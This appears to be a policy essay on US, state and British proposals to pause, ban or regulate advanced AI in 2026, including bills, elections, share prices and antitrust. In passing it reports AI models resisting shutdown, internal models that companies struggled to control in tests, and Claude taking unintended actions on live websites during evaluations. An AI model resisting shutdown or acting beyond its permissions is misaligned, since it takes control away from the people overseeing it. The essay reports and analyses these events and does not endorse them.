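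The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written the required rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

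Nobody can say how long this pause would last. Congress would have to fund the department and officials would have to write the rules, which could take years. A hostile Congress could prolong the pause by withholding money, and a president who disliked it could end it quickly by appointing officials who would write weak rules.

Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe". But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns about superintelligence, withheld its support because it wanted "a more measured approach".

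Other safety groups had already asked for less. A week before the bill's text appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to senators that set out a "minimum threshold" for any federal law. The signatories wanted binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They included the Alliance and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The new letter did not mention a pause. The institute may still want one, since the letter covered only the minimum its signatories would accept. Even so, a senator could meet the best-known safety groups' stated demands without voting for a pause.

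Neither chamber had passed the Sanders–Casar bill by early December. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders declared a national emergency over AI and again asked Congress for both the pause and the ban.

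### The Senate's milder bill

Republican and Democratic senators were negotiating a weaker bill at the same time. It would give AI developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with a role for federal courts. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block releases would not stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

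On 10 September, senators in the talks thought they might introduce the bill as early as the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next day they were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 29 September the main negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said they were at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

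The draft would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which was one source of trouble. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard and later published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The draft also had several rival bills, most of which Roll Call described in September.

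| Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune (in draft) | Duty of care and a power to block some releases |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Published safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control |
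| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A compulsory "kill switch" and a federal power to order shutdowns |

Every pair in the table except Sanders and Casar includes a Republican. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their measure (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but none of these measures had become law by early December.

By then the Democrats were planning to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres in January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). On 20 November they were still debating how to set guardrails quickly (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes their aim as preventing harm.

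Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and legal liability for developers (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Neither measure would halt development. In a letter to both candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the next leader to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026)). Such a ban would come much closer to a pause than audits would, although Hickenlooper only asked for it to be considered.

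Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, including at least eleven Republican senators if everyone voted. Unless he changes his mind, a federal pause before his term ends in January 2029 would need many Republicans in Congress to vote against him.

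### Why three states could legislate

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but they require much less of companies. California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law also takes effect then and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

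These laws avoid the main objections to a pause. A company that publishes a safety framework can keep training, so it does not fall behind China or lose its customers. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. This mildness seems to have helped the laws pass. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

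The laws may still help a later pause. Incident reports could give legislators evidence that they now get mainly from insiders, and auditors will gain experience that a regulator would need. But the laws have the same weakness as a treaty based on computing power. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall below the threshold. Anthropic would still have duties as a developer if even one of its models exceeded it.

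States are still adding to their AI rules. In September, Newsom signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies in California. A federal law could stop states from adding more, which gives companies a reason to support a national standard, provided it replaces stricter state rules.

### Elections and shareholders

The industry prepared for the November midterms with far more money than its critics had, including about $50 million that Build American AI held in August. The party promising more regulation still won control of Congress. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

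The exit poll result is surprising, since a January survey had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. AI probably did become more important to voters during the year. But the exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so it also counted people worried about electricity bills, and voters readily agree that an issue is important when a pollster names it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

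The industry may still have benefited from its political spending even though the Democrats won, since a political fund can support candidates in both parties. Companies that fear a pause can accept audits, and the new majority will probably choose between different kinds of guardrail. The public also prefers guardrails. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

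Share prices give some idea of how much a pause could cost. Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the election, and Smith thinks investors were reacting to the new Congress. Yet on 19 November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). By 4 December its shares were about 45% above the offer price, and buyers at that price presumably did not expect a long pause.

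If a pause cut Anthropic's first-day value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $175 billion, or 3,500 times what Build American AI had in August. Investors would have good reason to spend far more on politics if a pause looked likely to pass. The share sale also meant that more people would lose money from a pause, including some who had never thought about AI policy.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

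A pause might not need a law if companies agreed to it among themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit production. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

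The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four people saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. But the suit may make the companies more careful about turning a vague consensus into exact limits, which is the step that would slow AI development.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about work that a company does alone, but a joint limit on training is legally riskier. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause imposed by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Executives often cite antitrust to explain why voluntary coordination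 is difficult, but it also strengthens the case for legislation.

### Limiting data centres instead

Governments can restrict data centers without deciding what counts as dangerous AI, as many American communities have done. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Sanders's office, 2026), which Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, would stop new construction and upgrades nationwide. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. These export controls would partly answer the China argument, because they would also limit the computing power available to countries that did not slow down.

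A moratorium on construction would slow AI without stopping it. Suppose the computing power available to developers triples each year while algorithms become six times more efficient, so that together they multiply what developers can do by 18. If computing power stopped growing, the yearly factor would fall to six, and progress measured on a logarithmic scale would continue at about 62% of its previous rate. The slowdown would be greater if researchers also needed more chips to find better algorithms, as Kaplan's remark about research suggests.

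Local moratoriums have a much smaller effect, because developers can go elsewhere or meet many residents' objections by paying for a new power plant or using less water. Even so, many local officials can reject a data centre without waiting for Washington, which gives opponents of AI an advantage that the campaign for a pause lacks.

### The British proposal

In September, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support safeguards on superintelligence. On 30 November, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw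 a line in the sand*).

The proposed G20 compact would not require a pause. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain can bring the proposal to the two governments whose agreement matters most. They could still sign a promise of human control without changing anything, because the G20 normally works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members. Disclosure and independent checks could be more useful than that promise, because any later limit would depend on them.

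Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. That order makes sense if Britain wants every country to follow the same rules, but it also gives the government a reason to wait for countries that may never agree.

### Whether the companies slowed down

The companies could have slowed down without waiting for a government, as Johnson suggested, but they kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI had followed Astra with a newer version by late November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month. These releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise, since no executive had committed to a particular pace.

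Release dates are also a poor guide to development. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had struggled to control these models in tests, and many employees no longer believed they could release them safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

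Withholding a model from release can look like a slowdown from outside without being one. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, customers see fewer new products while the model helps build its successor. This is close to the danger Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

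The companies did change some of their practices. In October Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should make testing safer, but it does not limit training.

The promise to admit outside evaluators may be harder to keep. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. But evaluators need employees to speak to them frankly, and the three researchers feared the company had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

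Kaplan's December paper addresses a more basic problem, that companies cannot keep to a limit on the speed of AI development unless they can measure that speed. It shows that computing power alone is a bad measure, because Anthropic advanced the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed. A measure based on capability would be better, but it would have to cover models that companies have not released. Without capability data on those models, outsiders cannot tell whether development has slowed since September.
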